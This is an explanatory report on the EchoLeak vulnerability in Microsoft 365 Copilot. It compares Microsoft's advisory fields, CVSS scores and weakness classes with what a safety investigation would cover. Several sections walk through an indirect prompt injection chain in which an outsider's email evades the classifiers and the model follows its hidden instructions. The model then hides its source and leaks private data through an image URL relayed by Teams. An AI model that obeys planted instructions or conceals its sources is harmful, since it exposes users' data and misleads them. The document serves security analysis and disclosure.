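# One Copilot Data Leak Described Twice: as a Security Advisory and as a Safety Investigation Report

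## What happened in the Copilot leak

EchoLeak was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could send one email to someone whose employer used Copilot, and the assistant would then send some of that person's private work data to a server the outsider controlled, without the person clicking on anything. Aim Labs, the research group of the startup Aim Security, discovered the flaw in January 2025 and named it. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers that year, and both companies made it public on 11 June 2025. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalog that gives each flaw a number and a machine-readable entry called the CVE record.

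No one has reported an attacker using EchoLeak. The "leak" was a demonstration by researchers, and most of what is publicly known about how it works comes from Itay Ravia's write-up, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). Ravia heads the lab that found the vulnerability, which now belongs to the security company Cato Networks.

### How Copilot finds its answers

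A user types a request, or prompt, in Word, Outlook, Teams or another app, and Copilot replies with generated text. According to Microsoft's product overview, replies can draw on the internet and on work content that the user has permission to see, such as emails, chats and documents. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study of the flaw.

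Microsoft's training material divides the process into four steps. First, Copilot receives a prompt from a user. Second, it looks for relevant content, adds what it finds to the prompt and sends both to a large language model, which generates text. Third, it runs checks on the model's output, including security and privacy reviews. Fourth, it returns the answer to the app. The process starts only when the user asks something, and the meaning of "zero-click" will depend on that.

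Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches for relevant documents and puts them in the language model's input before answering. The model's training data does not include a company's internal files, so without retrieval it could not answer a question about last week's budget meeting. Copilot retrieves this content through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects it to the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats.

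Retrieval software often converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the software picks those nearest to the question. Ravia assumed that Copilot works this way when he explained the attack, but noted that Microsoft has not published the details of Copilot's retrieval engine. Whether Copilot fetches a text therefore depends largely on the text's subject. If an employee asks about parental leave, the search may turn up the official policy, a message from the personnel department and any email about parental leave that an outsider has sent.

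This allows indirect prompt injection, an attack in which the assistant reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if the user had given them. Microsoft (2025) explains that the application combines the outside text with the user's request and passes both to the model, which may mistake part of the outside text for a legitimate instruction. The attack needs no special file format and can use a plain text file.

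Programs can prevent older kinds of injection, such as those aimed at databases, fairly dependably by checking commands against a fixed grammar and keeping them apart from data. Prose has no such grammar, as Reddy and Gujral point out, and ordinary business emails are full of requests too. Microsoft concedes in *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, its guidance for builders of AI systems, that the AI cannot distinguish user input from external content, so traditional input checks are insufficient.

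Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on injection attacks, named three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Copilot met the first two by design, since people wanted an assistant that could read their files and their mail. Its protection therefore depended on detecting the malicious text or blocking the way out, and Microsoft had controls for both.

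### The chain, control by control

The sequence below is Aim Labs' account. Reddy and Gujral give the same account, but they worked only from public material and ran no tests, so their paper does not independently confirm it. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw and thanked Aim for reporting it, but its advisory does not describe the steps.

**An outside email enters the mailbox.** Only a company's own staff could use its Copilot, but anyone could email them, and Ravia reports that the attack worked without any restriction on the sender. The message first had to pass ordinary mail filtering, which looks for threats such as spam and malicious attachments. Reddy and Gujral assume that it gets through, because it contains only text and nothing overtly malicious. Microsoft (2026) later announced, in July 2026, that Defender for Office 365, its email security product, would screen messages for prompt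 injections. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes how Defender quarantines such messages before they reach a mailbox.

**A question from the user brings the email into Copilot's input.** The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked about a subject it appeared to cover. A short email on one subject would rarely come up, so Aim Labs wrote a long one that touched on many routine workplace topics. Retrieval software splits long texts into pieces, and each piece gave the email another chance to match a question. The control at this step was Copilot's permission check, which, according to Microsoft, limits Copilot to what the user already has permission to access. The employee was allowed to read an email in her own inbox, so the check let it through. The check worked as Microsoft intended, but it did not factor in who had written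 the text.

**The injection classifiers miss the instructions.** Microsoft had trained classifiers, programs that sort inputs into suspect and harmless, to catch what it calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA). They should have stopped the email before it reached the model. Aim Labs got past them by wording the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and not mentioning AI. It is unclear when the classifiers examined the email. Ravia places their failure at the start of his chain, before retrieval, while Microsoft describes classifiers working "at multiple layers".

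The model now had the outsider's text and the employee's private material in the same input, and it followed the outsider's instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information it could find and wrote it into a web address pointing to the outsider's server. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text causes the model to use trusted data without the user's consent.

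Accounts differ on how much data was within reach. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that the exposed data could include everything Copilot had access to. Ravia lists only what was in the model's context at the time, meaning the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched for the conversation, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organization. Ravia's narrower account fits the demonstrated mechanism better, although the difference might matter little over many conversations.

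**The link filter missed one form of link.** Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside websites from its answers. The filter recognized the common way of writing a link but missed another valid one. This allowed a weaker version of the attack, in which data left the company only if the employee clicked a link in the answer.

**The browser loads an image automatically.** Aim Labs removed the need for a click by having the model produce an image instead of a link. The same filter should have caught the image, but it had the same gap. When a browser displays a page, it requests each image from its address. Here the address contained the private data, so the request alone would deliver the data, even if no picture existed. Microsoft had already blocked a leak that used this technique, after a report from another researcher, Johann Rehberger.

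The next control did block a direct request to the outsider's server. It was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load a page's images and other material. Microsoft's list for the Copilot page had about thirty entries, most of them its own services, and did not include the outsider's server.

**A permitted Microsoft service passes the request on.** Aim Labs searched the permitted sites for one that would fetch material from elsewhere on request. It first found a function in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but this worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. It then found a Microsoft Teams service that had no such requirement. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed. Teams then contacted the outside server, which received the private data as part of the address. The policy limited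 which sites the browser could contact but did not control what a permitted server did next.

Source citations, the safeguard most visible to the user, also failed. Copilot normally lists its sources, and Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* presents these citations as something users can check. But the email included an instruction not to mention the email, which Copilot followed. Reddy and Gujral suggest that the employee would have seen, at most, something like a broken image.

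### What "zero-click" means here

Published accounts disagree about what the employee had to do. In the *Fortune* article *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) wrote that Copilot scans the user's emails in the background, reads the attacker's message and follows its instructions. If so, the arrival of the email would have been enough.

Ravia's write-up instead implies that Copilot acts on the email only after the user asks it a question. Much of it concerns how to make Copilot retrieve the email when the user asks about various topics, which would be unnecessary if Copilot acted on mail as it arrived. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* states that the attack begins when the victim asks Copilot about something the email refers to. Reddy and Gujral likewise assume a victim who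 uses Copilot at least occasionally, and Microsoft's four steps start with a user's prompt.

The evidence clearly favors the version in which the user asks a question. Goldman's sentence paraphrases an interview with Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder and chief technology officer, and may loosely describe indexing. Microsoft says that Copilot uses an index of work data to find relevant content, and software has to build an index before anyone can search it. Building the index would be a kind of background scanning, though it differs from giving an email to the model and letting the model act on it. This explanation is a guess, but it would account for the disagreement.

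"Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to open the email, click on a link or respond to the attacker. She did have to ask Copilot about a subject close enough to one in the email, so Ravia's statement that the attack did not rely on "specific user behavior" needs the word "specific". The qualification hardly matters for someone who uses Copilot all day, but a colleague who had Copilot and never asked it anything would, on this account, have lost nothing.

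### Timeline and known harm

Most of the dates before publication come from Gruss, as reported by Goldman. A few more come from the copy of the CVE record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim finds the flaw, after about three months of studying Copilot, and reports it to Microsoft | Goldman |
| 9 April 2025 | Reservation of the number CVE-2025-32711 | GCVE |
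| April 2025 | Microsoft attempts a first fix | Goldman |
| May 2025 | Microsoft finds further security problems around the flaw | Goldman |
| May 2025, possibly later | Microsoft completes the fix on its servers | Reddy and Gujral, who give May |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft publishes its advisory and Aim its findings | SecurityWeek |
| 14 June 2025 | The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists exploitation as "none" | GCVE |

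The date of the final fix is uncertain. Reddy and Gujral, citing Aim Labs, put it in May, but Ravia's write-up gives no date, and Gruss told Goldman that new problems were still turning up that month. A fix in late May would fit both accounts, as would one in the first days of June if Reddy and Gujral are slightly off. The CVE number was reserved in April, but this does little to narrow the date, because companies often reserve numbers in batches before they know which flaws will get them. The whole process took about five months, which Gruss considered very long for a repair of this kind.

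The public statements agree that there was no known harm to customers. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and a spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the issue "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organizations at risk, but that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer. Ravia also writes that no customers were affected, citing Microsoft.

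Fewer of these assurances are independent than it seems. Microsoft runs the servers and was in the best position to look for signs of an attack, so its word deserves considerable weight, but it did not explain in these statements what it had looked for or how far back it had searched. The leak is fairly described as a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but, as far as anyone knows, did not. The data that left Copilot did so during Aim's own tests.

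### Two documents for different readers

A security advisory is a short notice in which a vendor describes a flaw in its product, how serious it is and what customers must do. Its main readers run the product for a company and need to know whether they must act that day. EchoLeak required no action from them because Copilot is a hosted service, which runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a repair to such a service reaches every user at once. Microsoft used to have less reason to issue notices about flaws of this kind, but in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) it introduced CVE entries for its cloud services as part of a commitment to inform customers. Microsoft gave transparency as the purpose of the EchoLeak advisory, which is reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

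A safety investigation report explains how an event came about and recommends changes, without assigning blame or liability. It is for people who could prevent the next such event, including engineers working on similar assistants, the managers who set their priorities, and regulators. They would want to know why an outsider's email could end up in the same input as private files, and why the controls behind the classifier had gaps. No such report on EchoLeak appears to be public. Aim's write-up covers much of the technical detail, but Aim studied Copilot from the outside and could not see how Microsoft had made its decisions.

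## What Microsoft's security advisory says, field by field

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes in one batch, on the second Tuesday of each month. *Microsoft security update summary's for June 2025* (TripleHelix, 2025) reposts the company's notices on a security forum. The batch for 10 June, the day before the EchoLeak advisory, covered 66 flaws in Microsoft products. An administrator who looks after a company's computers has no time to study all 66, so she needs to know which affect software her company runs, which she has to fix herself and which cannot wait. Most of an advisory's fields exist to let thousands of administrators make those decisions in minutes.

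Several standards shape the advisory's fields. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers how vendors should receive reports of flaws and publish advisories. Under the standard, an advisory should identify the flaw and the affected products, describe the possible harm and explain the remedy. The CVE record format, which defines the entry in the public catalog, requires a description, an affected product and at least one link to a public source. Its optional fields include solutions, credits and a timeline.

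The standards body OASIS maintains the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a format for a whole advisory. Microsoft adopted it in November 2024 and said then that CSAF files are more for computers than for people. A large company can have a program compare each new file with a list of the company's software and alert someone only when there is a match. This works only if vendors put the same information in the same place every time.

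Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, the CSAF file for a different Copilot flaw (CVE-2026-26129) from May 2026, shows which fields the company fills in. They cover the product and whether it is fixed, the kind of weakness, the severity, the type of harm, any known attacks, the finder's name and the revision history. A separate note covers whether customers have to do anything. In a legal disclaimer, Microsoft provides the information "as is" and without warranty.

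The EchoLeak advisory is a page in Microsoft's Security Update Guide, the company's online list of flaws. The table below draws on exploitDog's copy of that page, GCVE's copy of the CVE record, and the notice that TripleHelix reposted. The evidence for the last row is weaker, as the discussion of credit below explains.

| Field | Question it helps to answer | Entry for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Does this concern a product we use? | M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability |
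| Description | What could an attacker do, and from where? | One sentence on "Ai command injection" |
| Affected product and version | Do we run an affected copy? | Microsoft 365 Copilot, version "-" |
| Severity | How soon should we look at this? | Critical, 9.3 out of 10 |
| Customer action required | Do we have to do anything? | No |
| Fix | What should we install or change? | Nothing, because Microsoft has already fixed the flaw |
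| Publicly disclosed | Could attackers already know about it? | No |
| Exploited | Should we hurry, and look for a break-in? | No |
| Exploitation forecast | Are attacks likely soon? | Less likely |
| Acknowledgments | Who found it? | Aim Labs and a Microsoft researcher |

### Title and description

The title gives the product and the type of harm, so an administrator whose company does not use Copilot can dismiss the advisory after reading one line.

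The advisory's title is less useful for telling one flaw from another. Microsoft gave the same title to the flaw of May 2026, and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published that June, covers a third flaw, CVE-2026-42824. Only the CVE numbers distinguish the three. Neither the title nor the description includes the name "EchoLeak", so an administrator who had read about EchoLeak in the news needed the CVE number to confirm she had the right page.

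The one-sentence description attributes the flaw to "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot", which "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". "Unauthorized" means that the attacker needs no account at the victim's company, and "over a network" means that he can attack from a distance. "Disclose information" means that he can obtain data he should not see. An administrator reading this learns that outsiders could have reached company data, but not that the attack began with an email.

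Microsoft seems to write these sentences from a template. The description in the June 2026 advisory opens with "Improper neutralization of special elements used in a command", and the part about the unauthorized attacker is the same word for word. Standard wording helps someone reading dozens of advisories find the part that matters to her. It also means that two flaws with quite different mechanisms can have nearly identical descriptions.

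### A product without a version

For installed software, the version is often the most useful field in the advisory. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32707* (2025) covers a flaw in NTFS, the Windows file system, and lists fifteen affected products. For one early release of Windows 10, the affected builds run from 10.0.10240.0 up to, but not including, 10.0.10240.21014. An administrator can check the build number on each machine running that release. If it is below 10.0.10240.21014, the machine needs the update, and she can check again afterward to confirm that the update worked.

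The EchoLeak record has a dash in this field, which is accurate because Copilot is a hosted service and customers have no build number to look up.

But unlike a version range, a dash doesn't show where a flaw ends. In GCVE's copy of the record, the dash appears beside the status "affected", and nothing indicates that the flaw is gone. Copilot was still listed as affected in 2026, long after the repair. The CSAF file from May 2026, which covers another Copilot flaw, gives the product's status as "fixed". Microsoft had repaired both flaws on its own servers, so the difference comes from how the company filled in the two formats.

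The record also contains a product code, which programs use to match flaws to software. Microsoft's code has an asterisk in the version position, meaning any version, so a program that relied on this code alone would flag every company with Copilot. The US National Vulnerability Database, which republishes CVE records with its own additions, has a dash there, meaning that versions do not apply. According to the change history in OpenCVE, a tool for tracking CVE records, the code with the asterisk was added in February 2026.

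A tag in the record, "exclusively-hosted-service", should prevent this mistake. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would use the tag for flaws that require no action from customers. A program that recognizes the tag can skip the record, but one written for installed software may ignore the tag.

Some Copilot flaws require administrators to act, because some software with that name runs on the customer's computers. For example, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot for Desktop Spoofing Vulnerability* concerns the desktop app, and its customer action field is marked "Required".

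### The fix

Microsoft gives its main message to customers in a short question and answer about why the advisory has no links to an update or instructions. exploitDog's copy has the answer: "This vulnerability has already been fully mitigated by Microsoft." Customers don't need to do anything. The notice of 11 June also has "No" next to "Customer action required".

Other notices from the same month show why administrators look for that word. CVE-2025-21204, a Windows flaw from April, had a "Yes" in the same field, and Microsoft revised its advisory in June to explain what customers had to do beyond installing the update, including running a script. For EchoLeak, an administrator could read "No" and go on to the next notice.

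"Fully mitigated" describes the result of the repair, but the advisory does not explain what Microsoft changed or give the date the last change took effect. Administrators can confirm a Windows update by checking the build number. They have no comparable check for Copilot, which is normal for a hosted service, so they have to rely on Microsoft's statement.

Some vulnerability databases misreported the fix. OpenCVE displayed "No vendor fix or workaround currently provided", which contradicts Microsoft. This is probably because Microsoft left out the CVE record's optional field for solutions and put its explanation on its own page. The only signs of a fix in the record are the label "patch" on the link to Microsoft's advisory and a short code attached to the severity score. CVEFeed, another database, advised readers to "Update M365 Copilot to the latest version", which customers cannot do.

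The security company Sophos described the fix as a patch already "pushed to customers", which is closer to the truth, although customers had nothing to install. All of these descriptions suit installed software, where customers remove a flaw by installing a fix. Most of the errors would only waste an administrator's time, but the one in OpenCVE could make her think Copilot was still exposing her company's data.

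Sophos also left EchoLeak out of its statistics for June. Its summary lists no flaws with a severity score of 9.0 or more, with a footnote excepting EchoLeak and a 9.8-rated flaw in Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office tasks. Sophos excluded the Power Automate flaw because Microsoft had dealt with it before the monthly release, and it treated EchoLeak the same way. This count is sensible for readers planning a month of updates, but less useful for judging how serious the month's flaws were, since it leaves out the two with the highest scores.

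### Why Microsoft published an advisory that asks for nothing

Until a few years ago, Microsoft would probably not have published an advisory on EchoLeak. Microsoft said in 2024 that cloud companies used to generally keep quiet about flaws they had found and fixed in their own services unless customers had to do something. They reasoned that customers with nothing to install needed no more information to stay secure.

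The CVE program's rules reflected this view. In 2019 the program added rule 7.4.4 for flaws in cloud services. Microsoft reported in 2022 that the rule allowed a CVE number if the flaw "requires customer or peer action to resolve". At the time, Microsoft issued numbers for cloud flaws only when it wanted customers or the industry to take specific action. EchoLeak would have had difficulty meeting that test because Microsoft could fix it alone.

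The argument for the old approach was that administrators will pay attention to a CVE number if it nearly always means they have work to do, and notices about completed repairs could make them less attentive. The drawback was that a serious flaw in a service used by thousands of companies could appear and be fixed without any public entry, unless the people who found it decided to publish.

The program later changed its guidance for CVE Numbering Authorities, the organizations that may assign CVE numbers. Microsoft is one of them and assigns numbers for its own products. Under the new rules, an authority should disclose a flaw and give it a number if the flaw could cause significant harm or requires "action or risk assessment" by others. Microsoft emphasized the "or" between these two conditions, because it means significant harm is enough even when customers have nothing to do. The word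 "should" makes the rule a strong recommendation that leaves the authority some discretion.

Microsoft made a firmer commitment on 27 June 2024, when it announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act. EchoLeak qualified because Microsoft rated it Critical. The commitment would not cover a cloud flaw with the next rating down, Important, although Microsoft could still choose to publish it. Microsoft's own severity rating can therefore determine whether the public hears about a flaw in a hosted service.

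Microsoft acknowledged that not every customer would want to spend time on the new advisories, and added a column to the Security Update Guide to let readers filter them out. This keeps some of the benefit of the old approach, because busy administrators can hide everything that requires no work. The volume was modest in June 2025. The notices that TripleHelix reposted include three such flaws, all rated Critical: the one in Power Automate, EchoLeak, and one in a set of Microsoft's business software tools.

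In the policy, Microsoft gave these advisories a second purpose, writing that openness about repaired flaws would help the company and its partners "learn and improve". But the EchoLeak advisory still has the same fields that administrators use to decide about updates.

### "Exploited: No"

When a vendor publishes a flaw in installed software, attackers can study the fix to work out what was wrong, while customers try to install it before they are attacked. Administrators can use the advisory's entries on exploitation to see how far attackers have got. In June 2025, for example, attackers were already using a Windows flaw, CVE-2025-33053, and Sophos urged customers to give it priority. An administrator who sees "Exploited: Yes" will install the update quickly and may also search her systems for signs of a break-in.

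Microsoft had finished the repair before it published anything, so only the second task could matter for EchoLeak. A customer might still want to know whether an outsider had taken her company's data, and Microsoft answered that question for all customers with a single "No."

In the CSAF file from May 2026, exploitation status is one line of text, "Publicly Disclosed:No;Exploited:No". Like Microsoft's statements to the press, the advisory gives no evidence that would support "Exploited:No", and the standard entry has little room for any. It could mean that Microsoft had searched thoroughly and found nothing. It could also mean that no one had reported an attack, which would be much weaker evidence, since a victim of EchoLeak would have had little reason to notice anything.

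The advisory's "Exploited: No" can sound more definite when others repeat it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft as saying that the flaw "has not been exploited in the wild", meaning against real targets. This is a fair paraphrase, but a reader might take it for the result of an investigation.

Microsoft wrote in 2022 that it notifies customers when it detects that an incident has affected them, and that it directs these messages to the affected customers where possible. A company that received no such message about EchoLeak therefore has some further reassurance, but it is limited because both the message and the public "No" depend on what Microsoft was able to detect.

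Administrators can use the entry "Publicly disclosed: No" to judge whether attackers could have learned about the flaw before the advisory came out. The entry stopped being useful that same day, when Aim published its findings and anyone could read how the attack worked.

Microsoft's forecast, "Exploitation Less Likely", is hard to interpret. Sophos describes these forecasts as estimates for the 30 days after a release. They are useful for installed software because some customers update slowly and remain exposed. No customer could be running an old copy of the Copilot service, so if the repair worked, there was nothing left to attack. Microsoft may have reached the same conclusion, because the June 2026 advisory has "N/A" in this field.

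Outside forecasts have the same problem. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model, estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. According to OpenCVE, the EPSS estimate for EchoLeak rose from 0.14% in mid-July 2025 to 11.3%, long after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. The increase may reflect public interest, including the six pieces of attack code that CVEFeed counted on GitHub. An administrator who prioritized her work by EPSS alone could put EchoLeak ahead of flaws she could fix.

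### Credit

The acknowledgments are for the people who find flaws and don't help an administrator decide anything. Microsoft's *Acknowledgements* page thanks researchers who privately reported flaws in its online services and worked with the company to fix them. A researcher who finds a serious flaw could publish it immediately or sell it. Public credit gives her a reason to wait, because she can show it to employers and clients. Microsoft also pays for reports, and in 2022 it said it had paid more than $13 million over the previous year.

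A secondhand transcription of the EchoLeak advisory credits two parties, Aim Labs and a researcher named Arantes "with Microsoft". The credit to Aim is well supported: TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that Microsoft had thanked Aim Labs for its responsible disclosure, and Microsoft made a similar statement to *Fortune*. The credit to Arantes is less certain but plausible, because Microsoft named one of its employees, Estevam Arantes, as the finder of the Copilot flaw of May 2026.

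Microsoft often credits its own staff, and several appear on the acknowledgments page for January 2025. If the transcription is right, Arantes might have found EchoLeak independently of Aim, or he might have found one of the further problems that came up while Microsoft was repairing it. Public documents don't show which, though the answer would help show whether Microsoft's checks could have caught the flaw without outside help.

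A CVE number makes credit more valuable. On its page for January 2025, Microsoft credits the listed researchers only for "Online Services", with a dash where a reference could go, so readers cannot tell what any of them found. Aim could point to a numbered flaw with a Critical rating, and did so in a press release on Business Wire. In it, Aim announced the research together with a launch of its own and called EchoLeak the first AI vulnerability to receive a "no-action CVE" from Microsoft. Aim had a commercial interest in making the discovery sound important, so its superlatives call for caution, but Microsoft itself confirmed the flaw and rated it Critical.

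None of this credit appears in the CVE record. The format has an optional field for credits, but GCVE's copy of the record doesn't include it. Microsoft's part of the record has only one link, to Microsoft's own advisory, which describes the flaw in one sentence. The CVE Program added a second link, to Aim's page on the flaw, in a separate part of the record on 4 August 2025, nearly eight weeks after publication. That link has no title or label, and the finders' name for the flaw appears in the record only as "echoleak" in the link's address.

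## Severity scores and weakness classes

The CVE record summarizes the technical side of EchoLeak in two entries, a severity score and a weakness class. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The weakness class comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalog of the kinds of mistake that leave software open to attack. A program can sort thousands of flaws by these two entries alone. Both entries are open to dispute for EchoLeak. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5, and Microsoft replaced its original weakness class eight months after publication.

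### How CVSS rates a flaw

The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports computer security response teams. Microsoft and the NVD both used version 3.1, in which an analyst rates a flaw on eight base metrics and a formula converts the ratings into a score. FIRST labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 High and scores of 9.0 or above Critical.

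GCVE's copy of the record contains both sets of ratings, which differ only on scope and integrity. The figures in parentheses are the constants that FIRST assigns to each rating.

| Metric | What it rates | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
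| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | Whether anyone besides the attacker must take part | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Whether the harm crosses into something under separate access control | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much protected information the attacker gets | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
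| Integrity | How far the attacker can alter information | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | None (0) | None (0) |

Most of the shared ratings follow directly from the attack. The outsider needed only to send an email, and Copilot kept running. Confidentiality is rated High if the attacker gets everything in the affected component, or if he gets only some restricted information whose disclosure does direct, serious harm. A High rating is therefore reasonable on both the wide and the narrow account of what Copilot could leak.

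Attack complexity is rated Low even though Aim Labs had to get past the injection classifiers, the link filter and the content security policy. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker already knows the target's default defenses. If the attack then works repeatedly, its complexity is Low. Aim's months of research and the number of controls that failed don't affect the rating, so a flaw behind one weak filter can get the same rating as a flaw behind four.

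### From 7.5 to 9.3

The formula has one part for how easy the attack is and another for how much harm it does. Microsoft and the NVD agree on the first part, which FIRST calls exploitability:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The harm calculation begins by combining the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Microsoft's ratings give 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568. The NVD's give 0.56, because they include harm only to confidentiality.

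Scope then determines which formula applies. For an unchanged scope, the analyst multiplies the combined harm by 6.42, adds exploitability and rounds up to one decimal place. The NVD's score works out as follows:

6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

For a changed scope, the harm formula is steeper, and FIRST multiplies the total by 1.08. Microsoft's score works out as follows:

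7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3

Changing one rating at a time separates the two disagreements.

| Scope | Integrity | Before rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None (the NVD's ratings) | 7.482 | 7.5, High |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.104 | 8.2, High |
| Changed | None | 8.510 | 8.6, High |
| Changed | Low (Microsoft's ratings) | 9.293 | 9.3, Critical |

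EchoLeak is Critical only if Microsoft rated both metrics correctly. Even then, the label is imprecise, because FIRST fitted its formula to severity levels that a group of specialists had proposed and accepted errors of up to 0.5. FIRST's own example is that a combination of ratings the specialists expected to be High may score as much as 9.3, which is in the Critical range.

The disagreement over Scope is harder to resolve. FIRST defines Scope through the "security authority", the mechanism that decides who may access what. The scope changes when a flaw in a component under one authority harms something under another. Here the flawed component was Copilot, and the harm was to emails, files and chats. The NVD's entry gives no reasons for its rating, but the rating can be defended. Copilot reads work content with the user's own permissions and opened only what the employee could have opened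 herself. On this view, the assistant and the mailbox belong to one system with one set of access rules, so the scope does not change.

The case for Microsoft's rating starts from the outsider, who had no permission to read anything and used hers. FIRST does let a component with its own access rules share another's scope, but only if it serves that other component alone, like a database with a single application. Mailboxes and SharePoint sites have many uses besides Copilot, so this exception does not cover them. Microsoft's rating seems somewhat better supported, but FIRST's definition leaves room for both, because an assistant that borrows its user's permissions has no obvious boundary of its own. (Ravia's phrase "LLM scope violation" is a separate use of the word and doesn't settle the rating.)

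The integrity ratings depend on what counts as tampering. The attacker did not alter any email or file in any account of the leak, but he did alter Copilot's answer, which contained an image the employee had not asked for and did not cite the email. FIRST defines integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", and people act on an assistant's answers, so a rating of Low fits. A rating of None would be correct only if the metric covered stored data alone.

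*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) suggests that prompt injection generally affects integrity more than confidentiality, based on three language models' ratings of eight attacks. In EchoLeak, confidentiality mattered more, since the altered answer was mainly a way to get data out.

Administrators may see either score. Intruder, a security company, lists 7.5 as the primary rating on its tracking site. vuln.today, another tracker, lists 9.3 as the only rating and attributes it to the NVD. The vuln.today page may be older than the NVD's own rating, but GCVE's copy gives no date for that rating.

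### Whether the user takes part

Microsoft and the NVD both rated user interaction "None", although Copilot retrieves the email only after the employee asks it something. Under FIRST's definition, the rating depends on whether the flaw can be exploited "solely at the will of the attacker" or whether another user, or a "user-initiated process", must participate. A user initiates Copilot's search, so on a plain reading the rating should be "Required".

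One argument for "None" is that the attacker did not have to trick the employee into doing anything, since asking questions is what Copilot is for. An attacker who emailed enough people could expect one of them to ask about a suitable subject. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, reflects both views. It lists an ordinary request, such as summarizing recent emails, as a step in the attack, but describes the leak as happening without a human user's involvement.

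But FIRST's wording concerns participation, not trickery, so "Required" still fits better. The change would lower exploitability from 3.887 to 2.835. Microsoft's score would fall from 9.3 to 8.2 (High), and the NVD's from 7.5 to 6.5 (Medium).

CVSS 4.0, the newer version, has a middle rating for user interaction, "Passive". CERT/CC's *User Interaction*, a reference page from a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, defines "Passive" as limited, involuntary interaction in which the user does not override any protection, and "Active" as specific, conscious interaction with the system and the attacker's material. EchoLeak's final form fits "Passive", while Aim's weaker version, in which the employee had to click a link, would probably be "Active". Version 3.1, read strictly, rates both "Required", so its rating doesn't show the difference that made the discovery notable.

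CVSS 4.0 also drops the scope metric. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organization, explains that analysts instead consider whether the attack might affect a "subsequent system" besides its target. An analyst would still have to decide where Copilot ends and the mailbox begins. No CVSS 4.0 score for EchoLeak seems to be public. In April 2026, the entry at INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still listed the score as "Pending analysis".

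### The weakness class

Microsoft first filed EchoLeak under CWE-77, command injection. In the classic case, a program builds a command from text someone has typed and fails to remove characters with a special meaning, so part of the text runs as a command. According to OpenCVE's change history, the classification changed to CWE-74, the general class for injection, on 20 February 2026. INCIBE's entry still listed CWE-77 two months later, and Microsoft's description still begins "Ai command injection".

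The full names of both classes refer to "special elements", such as a quotation mark that ends a piece of data and starts a command. The instructions in Aim's email were ordinary sentences and contained no such elements to remove. CWE-74 arguably fits a later part of the chain better. Its name refers to output that a downstream component uses, and the browser used Copilot's answer. The link filter was supposed to neutralize outside links and images in that answer, but it missed one form. The record gives no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether Microsoft had the filter in mind.

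MITRE, the US nonprofit that maintains the catalog, added a class for prompt injection, CWE-1427, in November 2024, seven months before the EchoLeak advisory. *CWE-1427* describes a product that builds prompts from outside data so that the language model cannot distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. It also warns that sources used in retrieval-augmented generation may be malicious. This description is much closer to what happened in Copilot than a missed special character is.

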